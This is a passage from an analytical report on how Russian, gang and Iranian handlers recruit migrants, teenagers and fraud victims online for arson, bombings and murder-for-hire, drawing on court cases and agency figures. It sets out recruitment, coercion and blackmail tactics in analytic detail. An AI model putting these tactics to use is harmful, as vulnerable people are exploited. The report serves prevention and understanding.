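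Some offers in the American case began with the most serious crime, whereas recruiters usually work up to it from small tasks. Yuri Khrameev allegedly offered an American $25,000 to murder a dissident in Lithuania. When the man refused, Khrameev suggested burning a warehouse or attacking an electricity substation instead. Another defendant allegedly offered a US resident $40,000 for a killing and, after he refused, asked whether he knew someone else who would do it. Starting with the worst crime avoids weeks of small errands, but anyone who refuses already knows what the principal wants and could tell the police much more than a recruit who left the Polish group after a few leaflet jobs.

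### The attacks and their results

The broadcasters found that Dios gave his orders over about four months in 2024.

| Place | Target | Result | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw and Radom, Poland | Two building-supply depots | Both set on fire | Proceedings continuing in January 2026 |
| Prague, Czech Republic | Buses | Set on fire | Eight years in prison |
| Ilfov County, Romania | Oil, gas and waste sites | Arrest during scouting | Six years in prison |
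| Šiauliai, Lithuania, 17 September | Equipment for Ukraine's armed forces | Attempt abandoned | On trial |
| Šiauliai, Lithuania, 22 September | The same equipment | No damage | On trial |

One Colombian set the fires in Warsaw and Radom, then travelled to the Czech Republic, where he burned the buses and scouted other places for later attacks. The organisers therefore kept using him after his first task, and he carried out every attack in the table that burned its target.

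The group's most valuable target was in Lithuania. TVC Solutions, a company in Šiauliai, was making mobile stations that analyse radio signals, worth up to €1.5 million, for the Ukrainian armed forces. Lrytas' *Žiniasklaida* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. Members of the group came to Lithuania to look at the site a few weeks before the attempted arson. On the night of 17 September, a Spaniard and a man with Spanish and Colombian citizenship arrived with materials to start a fire, but passers-by frightened them off. The two men left at once for Riga, where police arrested them the same day.

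Five days later, a Russian and a Belarusian who had travelled from Spain made the second attempt. They left believing the fire had caught, but the equipment had not ignited. Eurojust calls this attempt "successful, although no damage was caused", which is true only in that the men carried out their instructions.

The next day a Cuban woman arrived from Russia to assess the damage, prosecutors say, apparently because the organisers did not want to rely on the men's word. Sending an inspector directly addresses the problem of hidden action. The organisers needed one here because the two men would have reported a success in good faith, and even an honest film of the first flames could have given the wrong impression. But the first four people had achieved nothing, and checking the result put a fifth at risk, because she had to visit a place that someone had just attacked twice. Police arrested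 her as she was preparing to leave Lithuania.

Prosecutors also accuse a Colombian living in Spain of acting as an intermediary and making sure the group had money. Spain handed him over in May 2025. If the prosecutors are right, a recruiter who could book flights and send maps from Petrozavodsk still needed someone inside the EU to help with the payments.

### Two convictions and a closed trial

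The Czech court also ordered the arsonist to pay compensation and expelled him from the country indefinitely. Murillo received his six-year sentence for sabotage in September 2025, although he had only taken pictures. He told investigators that he had never intended to start a fire, did not know who he was working for and had accepted the trip as a way of reaching Europe before going on to Ukraine. His account could be true, since a recruit who has been sent a plane ticket can use it and skip the dangerous part of the job, but he had filmed the sites as instructed.

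Six people have been on trial behind closed doors in Šiauliai since early March 2026: the four men accused of the two attempts, the Cuban woman and the alleged intermediary from Spain. By early July the court had held 15 hearings and questioned most of the ten planned witnesses, according to Lrytas' *Šiaulių teismas pratęsė suėmimas visiems dėl nepavykusio teroro išpuolio kaltinamiems užsieniečiams* (2026). One defendant had admitted guilt and described what happened. The court extended all six defendants' detention by three months and set the next hearing for 1 September. Delgado reports that the trial began in April and that the accused pleaded not guilty, but these details probably belong to the parcel trial in Vilnius.

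In Lithuania, the maximum sentence for taking part in a terrorist group is 15 years. In mid-September the authorities were still investigating four more suspects. A confession from someone who took part could help prosecutors establish who gave the orders, but the hearings are closed, so the public may learn little of it until the judgment.

### Burning depots as NATO bases

The depots in Warsaw and Radom held construction supplies. Russian-language online media later published recordings of both fires and falsely presented them as sabotage against NATO military infrastructure. Footage of a burning building seldom shows what the building was used for, so a publisher can caption it as a military target even if the recruit never went near one.

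The quality of the attack matters much less to a principal who wants this kind of material. An untrained stranger has a far better chance of burning a builders' depot than of getting into a military base, and the two can look alike on a phone. El Money had to wait for British newspapers, but an organiser with friendly outlets can publish the film that the recruit sends as proof of completion.

A real fire in Radom makes the false part of the story easier to believe than an old film of some other fire with the same caption would, because local people and local news can confirm that something burned there.

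The recordings have limited value as propaganda. Russian-language reports may persuade readers that NATO cannot protect its bases, but they do little to frighten people in Warsaw who think a depot caught fire by accident. An attempt that causes no damage, like the second one in Šiauliai, gives propagandists almost nothing to show. The organisers also may not have planned the false story in advance. Eurojust does not say who passed the recordings on, and someone may have found a use for films that recruits had sent as proof. Sending the woman to Šiauliai suggests that the organisers still cared about physical damage, at least when the target was military equipment.

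### Travellers and residents

ICCT found that about half of its 172 known perpetrators lived outside the country they targeted, travelled there for the operation and left immediately afterwards. Most of these travellers came from central, eastern or southern Europe, particularly Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria, and received only a few hundred euros. Colombians have become involved more recently. ICCT notes that their involvement has grown as more Colombians have gone to fight on both sides in Ukraine, but it doesn't claim to know the cause.

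The main attraction for the principal is a wider choice of people. *Russia's low-level agents*, a Leiden University study of 145 such recruits, says that they give Russia considerable geographic reach as well as deniability. A recruiter working in Spanish can look for former soldiers in Colombia or migrants in Spain and send them wherever the target is. ICCT also argues that recruits who travel are less likely to be caught. They have no neighbours or workmates in the area to recognise them, and each country's police may see only one fire. The man who burned the Polish depots was still free to attack in Prague, and it took a joint team to connect the four countries' cases.

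But the rest of the group did badly. Murillo was arrested within days of landing, the first pair in Šiauliai did not get beyond the neighbouring country, and the woman who came to inspect the damage did not get out of Lithuania. Their lack of local knowledge may have contributed. Murillo was working from a satellite image, and a Colombian visitor filming oil wells outside Bucharest would have struggled to explain what he was doing. The refugees who put up cameras in Poland had ordinary reasons to be on a train or in a shop, although their local friendships also made their group easier to uncover.

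A visitor who left no trace is less likely to appear in ICCT's data than a resident who stayed nearby, so travellers may be more common and more successful than the known cases suggest.

Recruits from Colombia cost a handler more up front than local residents do, because the handler has to pay for their flights and lodging without knowing whether they will light the fire. A handler can offer a resident payment only on proof, and so loses no money if the resident stays at home.

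## Children, debtors and fraud victims used for attacks in Ukraine and Russia

Russian handlers working against Ukraine often recruit people who already live there, many of them children. Russian intelligence has drawn 365 minors into sabotage and terrorist attacks since the start of 2024, according to Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) figures reported in InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026). The SSU put this at 26.4 per cent of everyone recruited, which implies a total of nearly 1,400 people. In Russia, telephone fraudsters have stolen people's savings and then talked them into burning enlistment offices, banks and police cars. Mediazona, an independent Russian news outlet, counted 187 such attacks between the invasion and the end of 2024 in its investigation *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025).

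### What the Ukrainian figures cover

The share of minors among recruits has stayed at around a quarter while the total has grown. In April 2025 the SSU said that 22 per cent of recruits were minors, 55 per cent were unemployed and 7 per cent had earlier convictions, the Institute of Mass Information reported. A few months later the SSU had detained more than 700 people, about 175 of them under 18, according to Perepechko in *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*. The SSU's spokesman said that most had known what they were doing, but that handlers had deceived some.

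Prosecutors gave a much smaller number. They told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that they had named 45 recruited minors as suspects since February 2022. Courts had convicted 23 of them and were still trying the other 22. Neither agency has explained the gap between 45 and the SSU's figure of 365. Some children may be too young to prosecute, since criminal responsibility for the gravest crimes begins at 14 and the SSU has described a 12-year-old railway arsonist. The two agencies may also define recruitment differently. The figure of 365 is the SSU's own assessment, made by one side in a war.

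The National Police count terrorist attacks separately. By early June 2026 they had recorded 22 that year and solved 18, detaining 24 people, six of them aged 16 or 17, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Чверть затриманих - підлітки* (2026). Andrii Niebytov, the force's deputy head, said that people recruited through Telegram had committed 82 per cent of the solved attacks. This figure may be the share of attacks solved, because 18 is 82 per cent of 22 and no whole number of attacks out of 18 gives 82 per cent.

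Arson is still the most common job for minors, who usually target soldiers' cars, railway equipment or public buildings. Reporters at Radio Svoboda concluded in 2024 that Russia wanted the fires to look like the work of an underground movement resisting mobilisation. The SSU says that the share of bombings and attempted murders rose in 2025 and 2026. Police are also investigating the fatal poisoning of 23 soldiers, and the suspects include seven underage girls, according to Radio Svoboda's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових* (2026).

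### Money, games and blackmail

About 80 per cent of the recruited minors acted for pay, according to an analysis by a Ukrainian charity and the prosecutor general's office that Radio Svoboda cites. The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* reports that a 17-year-old it calls Vlad travelled 500 miles to plant a bomb in a conscription service van for a promised $2,000. The SSU was already watching him. A 14-year-old girl from Rivne was allegedly promised $1,000 for burning a military car, but never received it.

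The SSU finds that children are easier to recruit if they are bullied, short of money or lacking attention. Handlers sometimes tell them, falsely, that they are too young to be punished. In Kharkiv, the SSU says, handlers turned reconnaissance into a "quest game" in which children aged 15 and 16 went to locations they were sent and filmed what they found. Police say the girl from Rivne thought she was helping a Russian man she had met on Telegram, who had promised to get her to occupied territory. They suspect her of killing a soldier in January 2026, after a handler wrote to him in her name to arrange a meeting.

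Handlers threaten children who refuse payment or try to stop. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* describes a 14-year-old schoolgirl in Ternopil who refused payment. The recruiters then hacked her phone and threatened to publish intimate photographs of her. She made a bomb and tried to leave it near a police station, where Ukrainian officers detained her. In Odesa region, six pupils aged 13 to 15 had been burning soldiers' cars for money. When they tried to stop, the handlers threatened and blackmailed them, according to the SSU.

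Coercion has advantages over payment. A handler who pays must find money for every job, and a recruit who has earned enough can leave. A threat can be repeated for free, and it also works on people who don't want the money. In Poland, small first jobs showed handlers that a recruit was willing and reliable. Such jobs also help with coercion, because once a child has burned a car, the handler can threaten to report them to the police.

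Blackmail victims have a strong reason to ask for help. Handlers can make this less likely by posing as the people who would provide it, since a victim who believes the security service is threatening him is unlikely to call its hotline. 24 Kanal's *Российские спецслужбы, выдавая себя за СБУ* (October 2026) reported that Russian handlers posing as the SSU had blackmailed a 17-year-old into burning a logistics company's lorries near Kyiv.

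### Recruits killed by what they were carrying

In February and March 2025, bombs killed or injured several of the people carrying them. Most of what is known comes from the SSU, which says handlers tracked the carriers through their phones and detonated the bombs remotely.

| Place and date | Who carried the bomb | What the carrier knew | Who died | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivne, 1 February | Unemployed man, 21 | Unclear | The carrier | No trial reported |
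| Kharkiv region, early February | Schoolboy, 15 | Unclear | The boy and a soldier | Bomb-maker sentenced to 12 years |
| Kamianets-Podilskyi, 5 February | Delivery worker | Thought it was ordinary post | The delivery worker | Life and 15 years |
| Mykolaiv, 14 February | Woman, 42 | Thought it was money | The woman and three soldiers | Four teenagers suspected |
| Ivano-Frankivsk, 11 March | Boys of 15 and 17 | Knew it was a bomb | The older boy | Survivor suspected |

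The woman in Mykolaiv came from the Poltava region, about 300 kilometres away. The SSU says her handler had promised her quick payment for taking a bag of money to someone in the city. Four local teenagers aged 14 to 17 had made the bomb and given it to her. It exploded when she walked up to a group of soldiers outside a café, killing her and three soldiers and injuring seven other people.

According to a court report summarised by UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, she "also cooperated" with Russian representatives. That is compatible with the SSU's account, because she could have known she was working for Russia without knowing what was in the bag. The handler told the truth only to the people who needed it to do their part. The teenagers knew much more because they had built the device together, after one boy brought in three acquaintances at the handler's request.

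Russian media, including the newspaper *Izvestia*, suggested that the woman was a grieving mother taking revenge on military recruiters for the loss of her only son. New Lines found that the soldiers belonged to a demining unit and that her infant child was alive in a nearby hostel. Recruits who survived in London and Vilnius have been able to give their own versions in court, but this carrier was dead and could not contradict the false story about her motives.

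The evidence has been tested most thoroughly in the Kamianets-Podilskyi case. A 17-year-old college student and an older local man who was addicted to drugs had each answered offers of easy money on Telegram, and the same handler directed them separately. The student made the bomb and left it in a hiding place. The older man was supposed to collect it and take it to the enlistment office, but according to the SSU he was afraid that the Russians would kill him as an unnecessary witness. He hired a delivery worker to take it as an ordinary parcel. When the worker arrived, the handler set off the bomb, killing the worker and injuring seven people.

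The recruit was right about his employer and saved himself by putting a stranger in his place. The handler was tracking the parcel but apparently did not know or care who was holding it. New Lines, writing before the trial, listed the dead man alongside recruits killed in other attacks, which shows how easily an unwitting helper can be mistaken for a saboteur when nobody is left to explain. In July 2026 a court sentenced the man who had hired him, aged 35, to life imprisonment and the student to 15 years, according to UNN's *Довічне та 15 років ув’язнення* (2026).

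Most of these cases have a simpler explanation than the SSU's claim that Russia kills recruits to silence them. The bomb had to go off beside soldiers, and the carrier was the person who could get it there. Waiting for the carrier to walk away would have given the soldiers time to become suspicious. The carrier's death may have been acceptable to the handler rather than the purpose of the attack.

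The explosions in Ivano-Frankivsk are harder to explain in this way. The two boys had made two bombs in a rented flat, reportedly for $1,700, and were taking one to its intended target. According to the SSU, it exploded before they got there, and the other exploded in the flat at the same moment. An accident would not normally set off both bombs, and neither exploded at the target. The evidence for deliberate killing is therefore strongest in this case, but it depends on the SSU's account, which The Kyiv Independent's *Russian intelligence recruited teenagers for terrorist attack in western Ukraine, SBU claims* presented as a claim.

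If these explosions were meant to protect the handlers, they did so poorly. The bomb-makers in Mykolaiv, Kharkiv region and Kamianets-Podilskyi survived, and police found phones containing their messages. In two of the three cases, police arrested suspects within a day. The SSU says that the Kharkiv bomb-maker, an unemployed mother of three, cooperated with investigators, which reduced her sentence.

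After the deaths, the SSU warned anyone asked to "just bring a package" to an enlistment office or a police station that "they want to kill you". Officers have visited schools to give the same warning. The SSU also runs a chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man" where people can report offers. It had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025).

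By May 2025, almost 50 minors had told the police about attempts to recruit them, according to ZMINA's *Almost 50 children told police about attempted recruitment* (2025). By December 2026 the number had reached 285, according to a Facebook post by Niebytov quoted in InternetUA's *РФ вербує українських підлітків для диверсій* (2026). The rise could mean that the campaign is working, that recruiters are approaching more children, or both. Recruitment has not stopped. Niebytov wrote the post after two teenagers in Lviv had burned a police car. They filmed the result next to a leaflet with an order number so that the client could match the fire to the job.

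The Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union argues that recruited children are above all victims of a war crime. Courts can consider a defendant's age, as the one in Kamianets-Podilskyi did, but 15 years is still a very long sentence for something done at 17. A long sentence may deter others, but it also gives a frightened child who has already lit one fire a reason to obey a blackmailer rather than confess.

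### Robbed first, then told to start a fire

In Russia, the typical arsonist of this kind is old, does not oppose the state and believes she is helping it. Mediazona's counts show that such people quickly replaced opponents of the war.

| Year | Attacks prompted by fraudsters | Attacks in protest at the war |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | 92 | 1 |

Mediazona found another 105 attacks with a different motive or one it could not establish. The totals exclude at least 47 incidents at polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election, when fraudsters had people pour green dye into ballot boxes, among other things.

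Most of the attacks came in two bursts. At least 37 took place between 29 July and 3 August 2023, mainly at enlistment offices, and another 65 between 13 and 27 December 2024, with banks, police cars and shopping centres among the targets. The Interior Ministry recorded a similar number, 55 attempts to burn or bomb public buildings, vehicles and banks, between 18 and 26 December, and police arrested 44 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Police Arrest 44 Amid Wave of Arson Attacks* (2024). Most of those detained were pensioners, the state news agency TASS reported (cited in The Moscow Times, 2024).

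People posing as security officials told Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old from St Petersburg, that her savings were in danger. She borrowed 200,000 roubles (about $2,000) and moved the money to a "safe" account, which belonged to the thieves. The callers then told her that setting fire to an enlistment office would draw out the culprits so they could be caught. They appealed to her conscience and patriotism, promised a reward of 50,000 roubles and threatened her with a debt of a million roubles if she refused.

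On 1 August 2023 Kurbanova went to the office. She was so nervous that she dropped her bottle at the door, and she lit the spilled liquid. She recorded a report for her supposed colleagues and went home expecting their thanks. Two officers came to her door at two in the morning, and she did not realise they were there about a crime.

### How the callers secure obedience

Mediazona analysed 45 published verdicts, 24 of which describe the defendant's testimony in detail. These defendants had good reason to claim they had been tricked, but people in Kaluga, St Petersburg, Ulan-Ude and the Far East told much the same story, and it is hard to see how they could have coordinated it.

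The callers first claim to be bank staff, investigators or FSB officers and send forged identity cards. One had taken the identity of a real police official and invited his victim to look up his name and number online. This apparent authority matters because it makes the attack seem lawful. Kurbanova thought that the state had authorised her arson, whereas a recruit in Leyton knew that arson was a crime and wanted to be paid for it. None of the convicted fraud victims had clear anti-war views, and several courts noted their patriotism. The callers exploited a habit of obeying officials, which made loyal citizens easier to use than critics.

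The callers then frighten their victims, and keep them afraid by forbidding them to talk to relatives who might calm them and sometimes by phoning constantly. Galina Ivanova, 76, received "hundreds of calls" in the month before she tried to burn a minivan, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years for military recruitment office arson* (2025). The threat varies with the person. Callers told a 52-year-old sailor that his bank would pass details of a loan to the enlistment office, which might send him to fight in Ukraine to pay it off.

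Debt makes it much harder for fraud victims to break off contact with the callers. Those who have lost only savings can hang up and accept the loss, as Mediazona found most victims do, but those who also borrowed at the callers' request still owe the bank, often more than they can repay. Meduza's *At least 10 Russian military enlistment offices set on fire* (2023) reported that a 53-year-old man in St Petersburg took out several loans before "the bank's security officer" passed him to an "FSB agent", who promised to write off his debts if he set fire to an enlistment office door.

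Callers who have defrauded someone can offer to return the money in exchange for an attack, and the more they steal, the more they can offer. Dmitry Baranov, 21, said he had transferred three million roubles (€28,800) and then attacked an enlistment office in Yekaterinburg to get it back, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 34 attempted arson attacks recorded in Russia in December* (2024). Jake Reeves, who kept looking for arsonists in London partly because he hoped to recover an unpaid fee, had far less to recover.

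One case suggests that authority can be enough without financial pressure. Tuaita Shamsudinova, a single mother in Tver, tried to take out a loan as the callers instructed, but the bank refused her. She lost no money to them but still set fire to an enlistment office.

Robbing victims first also helps the fraudsters find people who will follow instructions. By the time a caller mentions a fire, the victim has believed a false official, kept the conversation secret, visited banks and sent money to a stranger. The Polish recruits went through a similar series of small tests, but their handler had to pay for each one, while the fraudsters profit from theirs. The fraudsters also supervise closely, since many victims stay on the phone throughout. Ekaterina Babaeva, from a village in the Nizhny Novgorod region, streamed the attack live while her 17-year-old son threw the petrol bomb.

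Refusing can be dangerous too. Petr Vetchinkin, an 18-year-old student, took his own life in Moscow shortly before New Year 2025. His mother said that strangers had been calling and messaging him all day, and that he had refused to carry out a terrorist act.

### Suspended sentences and 14-year terms

Russian courts treat these attacks as intentional crimes committed together with the callers. Mediazona knew of 56 verdicts. Thirty were suspended sentences, and 13 people went to prison. Sentences depend more on the charge than on what the defendant did. Olga Morozova, 77, lost 800,000 roubles of her own and her husband's savings, then set fire to a window at an enlistment office in Kaluga and broke the glass with a stone. The court convicted her of attempted arson and gave her a one-year suspended sentence. Kurbanova, who did much the same thing the next day, received ten years for terrorism.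 Babaeva received 13 years and her son four and a half.

Mediazona found no rule that explains who is charged with terrorism. It identified 28 such cases, ten of them in St Petersburg and the surrounding region, so where the victim lives seems to matter. Longer sentences have followed. In September 2025 a military court in Yekaterinburg gave Alexei Belozersky, aged 50, 14 years for a fire at an enlistment office. He had already repaid the 2,700 roubles of damage, and investigators never found the callers, according to The New Times' *50-year-old Yekaterinburg resident sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2025).

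Fraud victims still generally fare better than people who burned the same kinds of buildings in protest. Of 66 people or groups whose anti-war arson cases ended in a verdict, most went to prison, and 24 received ten years or more. Severe sentences may have helped to end that form of protest, but they are unlikely to deter people who believe they are working for the FSB.

### Who makes the calls

Russia blames Ukraine for the calls. The Prosecutor General's Office and the Interior Ministry said in August 2023 that the callers generally operated from Ukrainian territory and targeted the elderly, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities issue warning over phone scammers tricking citizens* (2023). The prosecutors have also claimed that "organisations connected with the Kyiv regime" finance the callers, while a senior manager at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said that about 40 per cent of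 the proceeds go to Ukraine's armed forces. Both claims could be true, but neither the prosecutors nor the manager has published evidence, and Ukrainian authorities distance themselves from the calls.

There is better evidence that fraudulent call centres exist in Ukraine. Journalists exposed one in Kyiv in 2020, before the full-scale invasion. Researchers at the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime later found job adverts in Dnipro that asked applicants whether they hated Russians and wanted to undermine the aggressor's economy. They concluded that the stolen money goes into offshore accounts and cryptocurrency and does not benefit Ukraine's economy.

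The fires are poor evidence of who ordered them. A thief who has emptied a victim's accounts makes no more money from an arson attack, so somebody must want the fires for another reason. The two bursts of attacks also suggest coordination, since dozens of callers are unlikely to have had the same idea in the same week by chance. But a patriotic criminal boss could have given the order as easily as an intelligence officer. In one incident, two women wrote the initials of Ukraine's military intelligence agency on a monument in Moscow, which might be a signature, a boast or an attempt to mislead.

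Some paid recruits in Russia resemble the Ukrainian teenagers. In June 2026 a military court sentenced four school pupils from Apatity, in the Arctic, to between six and eight years. One had met a stranger on Telegram while looking for money. He and a friend received 25,000 roubles for burning a broadcasting site and filming it, according to Vesti's *В Мурманской области за теракты осудили четырех школьников* (2026). They then brought in two others and burned railway vehicles. The state broadcaster's report calls the client an "unknown" contact and does not name Ukraine.

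The FSB said in October 2026 that within a year it had arrested 56 people aged 12 to 24 whom recruiters had found through a dating service, according to Radio Svoboda's *ФСБ отчиталась о подростках* (2026). Izvestia's *Опасные связи* (2026) describes a programme Moscow has started to teach pupils to recognise recruiters in online games and messaging apps.

Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation, warns in *Российские политические репрессии и политзаключенные в 2025 году* (2026) that it is often hard to tell whether defendants in such cases really dealt with Ukrainian intelligence, whether they knew it, and whether Russian officers provoked them or fabricated the evidence. Some people face prosecution for cooperating with impostors who claimed to represent the Freedom of Russia Legion, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine.

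Ukraine's services use people without telling them what they are part of. In June 2025 they attacked Russian bombers with drones hidden in lorries, and Memorial covers that operation in a chapter on people "used blindly" for major sabotage. This makes Russia's accusation about the telephone calls more plausible but does not prove it. The evidence linking Russian services to the bombings in Ukraine is stronger, because courts there have convicted recruits whose phones contained their handlers' messages. However, the SSU held those phones, and no handler has yet appeared in court. UNN's *СБУ викрила офіцера гру рф* (2026) reported that the SSU had named a Russian military intelligence officer, Artem Shmul, as a recruiter of minors in Odesa. The SSU had to notify him of the charges in his absence.

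## Teenagers hired for violence by gangs and by Iran

Criminal gangs also hire teenagers online, for shootings as well as arson. Police call this "violence as a service". A client pays for an attack, and other people find and equip an attacker whom the client never meets. Europol, the EU's police agency, says the practice began in Sweden and then spread across Europe, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. Britain and the United States say Iran has used the Foxtrot network, a Swedish gang, against Jewish and Israeli targets.

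### How the Swedish market divides the work

Foxtrot dates from 2021 and also smuggles drugs. It advertises violent jobs in group chats on Snapchat, Telegram and Signal, often to very young people who have no direct link to the gang, according to CPS's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot*. *Iran’s European proxies* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Foxtrot looks for children as young as 13 and that one online group, "Samurai Kids", had up to 11,000 members. Most members may never have considered taking a job, but a recruiter needs only a tiny fraction of a group that large to accept.

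In *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), the Norwegian police describe the gangs' use of young attackers as calculated. The gangs offer recruits money, status or a feeling of belonging, and use them to reduce the gangs' own risk and stay hidden from the police.

Europol distinguishes four roles in such an attack. Fiennes (2026) describes them in *Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. In April 2025 Europol started a task force, GRIMM, to investigate the whole chain. Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) reports the task force's arrests in its first six months.

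| Role | What the person does | Arrests in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator | Orders and pays for the attack from abroad | 6 |
| Recruiter | Finds attackers through messaging apps and games | 84 |
| Enabler | Arranges the logistics | 40 |
| Perpetrator | Carries out the attack | 63 |

The recruiter is an intermediary who works for the instigator, or principal. In the Polish railway case, one handler assigned the tasks, checked the photographs and paid. In the gang market, people can specialise in one of these jobs, and a recruiter who is good at persuading teenagers can work for one client after another. Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, called this arrangement "a cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme".

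Police arrested 14 times as many recruiters as instigators. Recruiters have to approach many strangers, any of whom may report them or keep their messages, whereas an instigator can deal with one or two trusted people. The arrests show that police can catch recruiters as well as the teenagers at the scene, but they catch the people who paid much less often.

Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* (2026) reported that the task force had made 280 arrests by the end of its first year. By then it had also identified more than 1,400 people linked to such violence, according to Euronews. More than two-thirds of the arrests came in the first six months, possibly because police began with suspects they already knew. In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five people accused of organising or recruiting for attacks, according to The Brussels Times'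 *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). Police suspect one of them, a man in his mid-twenties in Paris, of instigating preparations for a murder.

### A hired killer from Stavanger

Johannes Natland lived in Stavanger, Norway, and worked part-time in a pizza restaurant. According to *Norwegian teen sentenced to 20 years in prison for plotting murder* (Pylas, 2026), the Foxtrot gang found him while he was playing a game online, and a 17-year-old known as "Generalen" ("the General") hired him on its behalf. The job was to shoot someone in Britain for €25,000. A contact called "Agent 47" described the location to him as "Great Britain. As easy as can be."

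Natland flew to Manchester on an emergency passport on 17 March 2025, ten days after his eighteenth birthday. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Norwegian man convicted of conspiracy to commit murder in UK* (2026) describes how his handler, Agent 47, chose the flight, sent him to an address in Huddersfield, in northern England, to pick up money, and named a hotel. Natland then received maps, pictures and videos showing the location of a bag hidden in nearby woods. The bag contained a pistol, a revolver and ammunition.

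He told his girlfriend that he was "going on a crazy mission" to kill someone, and sent her a selfie with one of the guns. When a friend in Norway asked whether he had tried the weapons, he replied that they would be "tested on the guy". Armed officers arrested him in his hotel room at about 5.15 a.m. on 19 March, hours before the planned killing. British police credited their work with Norwegian colleagues.

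Natland admitted having the guns but denied intending to kill anyone. He said he had planned to shoot himself in the foot because he feared what would happen if he refused the job. At a retrial, a jury deliberated for more than 17 hours and convicted him of conspiracy to murder in July 2026. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, who had also sentenced the Leyton arsonists, gave him 20 years in October. She said he had ignored "numerous opportunities" to extricate himself, and she was sure that only the police had prevented the killing.

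A Norwegian court had already sentenced Generalen to 14 years for attempting to contribute to a murder. By October 2026 the Norwegian police had charged three more people, and prosecutors were deciding whether to indict them. Investigators have identified a recruiter as well as the attacker. They have not established who the target was, and nobody has publicly named the client.

### What a gang can supply

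Natland's first known job was a murder. Nobody is reported to have tested him first with posters or graffiti, as Andriy did with his recruits in Poland and El Money did with Lavrynovych. The gang could skip such tests partly because it had other ways of making a stranger useful.

The most obvious thing a gang can provide is weapons. Natland collected two guns within two days of landing in Britain, where guns are hard to get. Somebody had to obtain them, bring them to Huddersfield and hide them. By contrast, the organisers of the parcel fires allegedly needed almost a month to get their devices posted, and Dylan Earl was still looking for someone who could cause an explosion in Mayfair when police arrested him. Foxtrot already smuggles drugs, so it presumably has people who can move illegal goods and places to leave them. British police have since arrested a 27-year-old man on suspicion of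 taking part in the conspiracy, and two men in Bradford over a stolen car. They released all three while continuing to investigate.

The gang or its local contacts could also provide cash. Natland had £2,000 when officers arrested him, whereas most of the young men convicted in Britain of working for such online figures never got their money, according to Reuters' *Amateur saboteurs*. Cash for food and a hotel gives a recruit some evidence that his employer is real, even if the main fee never arrives.

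Reputation works similarly. A teenager who has heard of Foxtrot has reason to think that it can pay and that it punishes people who let it down. Natland's defence relied on a fear that many people in his position would share, although the jury did not accept that he meant to avoid the killing. A foreign handler can also make threats, as El Money allegedly did, but has to convince the recruit that somebody nearby will carry them out. A gang with members in the area may already have shown that it carries out its threats.

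Some recruits may also get training, unlike the men who learned their work from Telegram messages. Europol said the cases behind the arrests in Spain, Morocco and France involved recruits who had been trained to kill and supplied with weapons.

A state that hires through a gang gives up some control. Every extra person in the chain can talk, boast or be arrested. The gang also delegates to people who are hardly more experienced than the attackers. Generalen, for example, was younger than the man he hired. Police were watching gangs like Foxtrot long before any foreign government hired them, so a plot can fail because of an investigation unrelated to espionage.

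### How closely Foxtrot's work is tied to Iran

There is strong evidence that Natland worked for Foxtrot but only weak evidence that he worked for Iran. Without knowing the target, nobody can say whether Iran had a reason to want that person dead. Foxtrot could have been acting for another client or settling its own dispute. Helen Flanagan, London's counter-terrorism chief, said that someone in Foxtrot was "clearly" giving Natland his tasks and that the gang had organised violence for Iran. She did not say that Iran had ordered this killing, and prosecutors did not need to prove it to convict him of conspiracy to murder.

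The wider link between Foxtrot and Iran rests mainly on government statements. In 2025 Britain imposed sanctions on the network and its leader over "violence against Jewish and Israeli targets in Europe on behalf of the Iranian regime", according to ABC News' *Norwegian teenager convicted for his role in murder-for-hire* (2026). The sanctions freeze their assets, and ministers can impose them without the proof a criminal trial requires and can rely on unpublished intelligence. Fiennes writes that gang members working for Iran used social media to recruit teenagers for attacks on Israeli properties in Sweden, and that Iran has relied increasingly on criminal networks in Europe since 2018.

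A British judge made a much firmer finding in another case, in which two Romanians, Nandito Badea and George Stana, went to prison in July 2026 for stabbing Pouria Zeraati, a journalist at the Persian-language television station Iran International, in a London street. According to *Romanians sent to prison for stabbing Iran International journalist* (Tahir, 2026), the judge found that they had acted on behalf of Iran. This shows that Iran has used non-Iranians to carry out an attack in Britain, but not that it was behind any of Foxtrot's jobs.

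### Recruiting Israelis without a gang

Iran has also recruited people directly inside Israel. Fiennes writes that it searched for recruits on social media after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and the war that followed. Most of the recruits were young men, and they came from many parts of Israeli society. Some were minors, and several were soldiers or reservists. Iran offered them money for a series of increasingly serious "missions", including spying, vandalism and arson.

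This is much more like the Polish railway case than Natland's. Iran has no embassy in Israel where its officers could meet people, so it has an even stronger reason than Russia to recruit by message. A soldier or reservist may also know things that a teenager hired for one attack does not, which gives the handler a reason to stay in contact.

### The attacks claimed by HAYI

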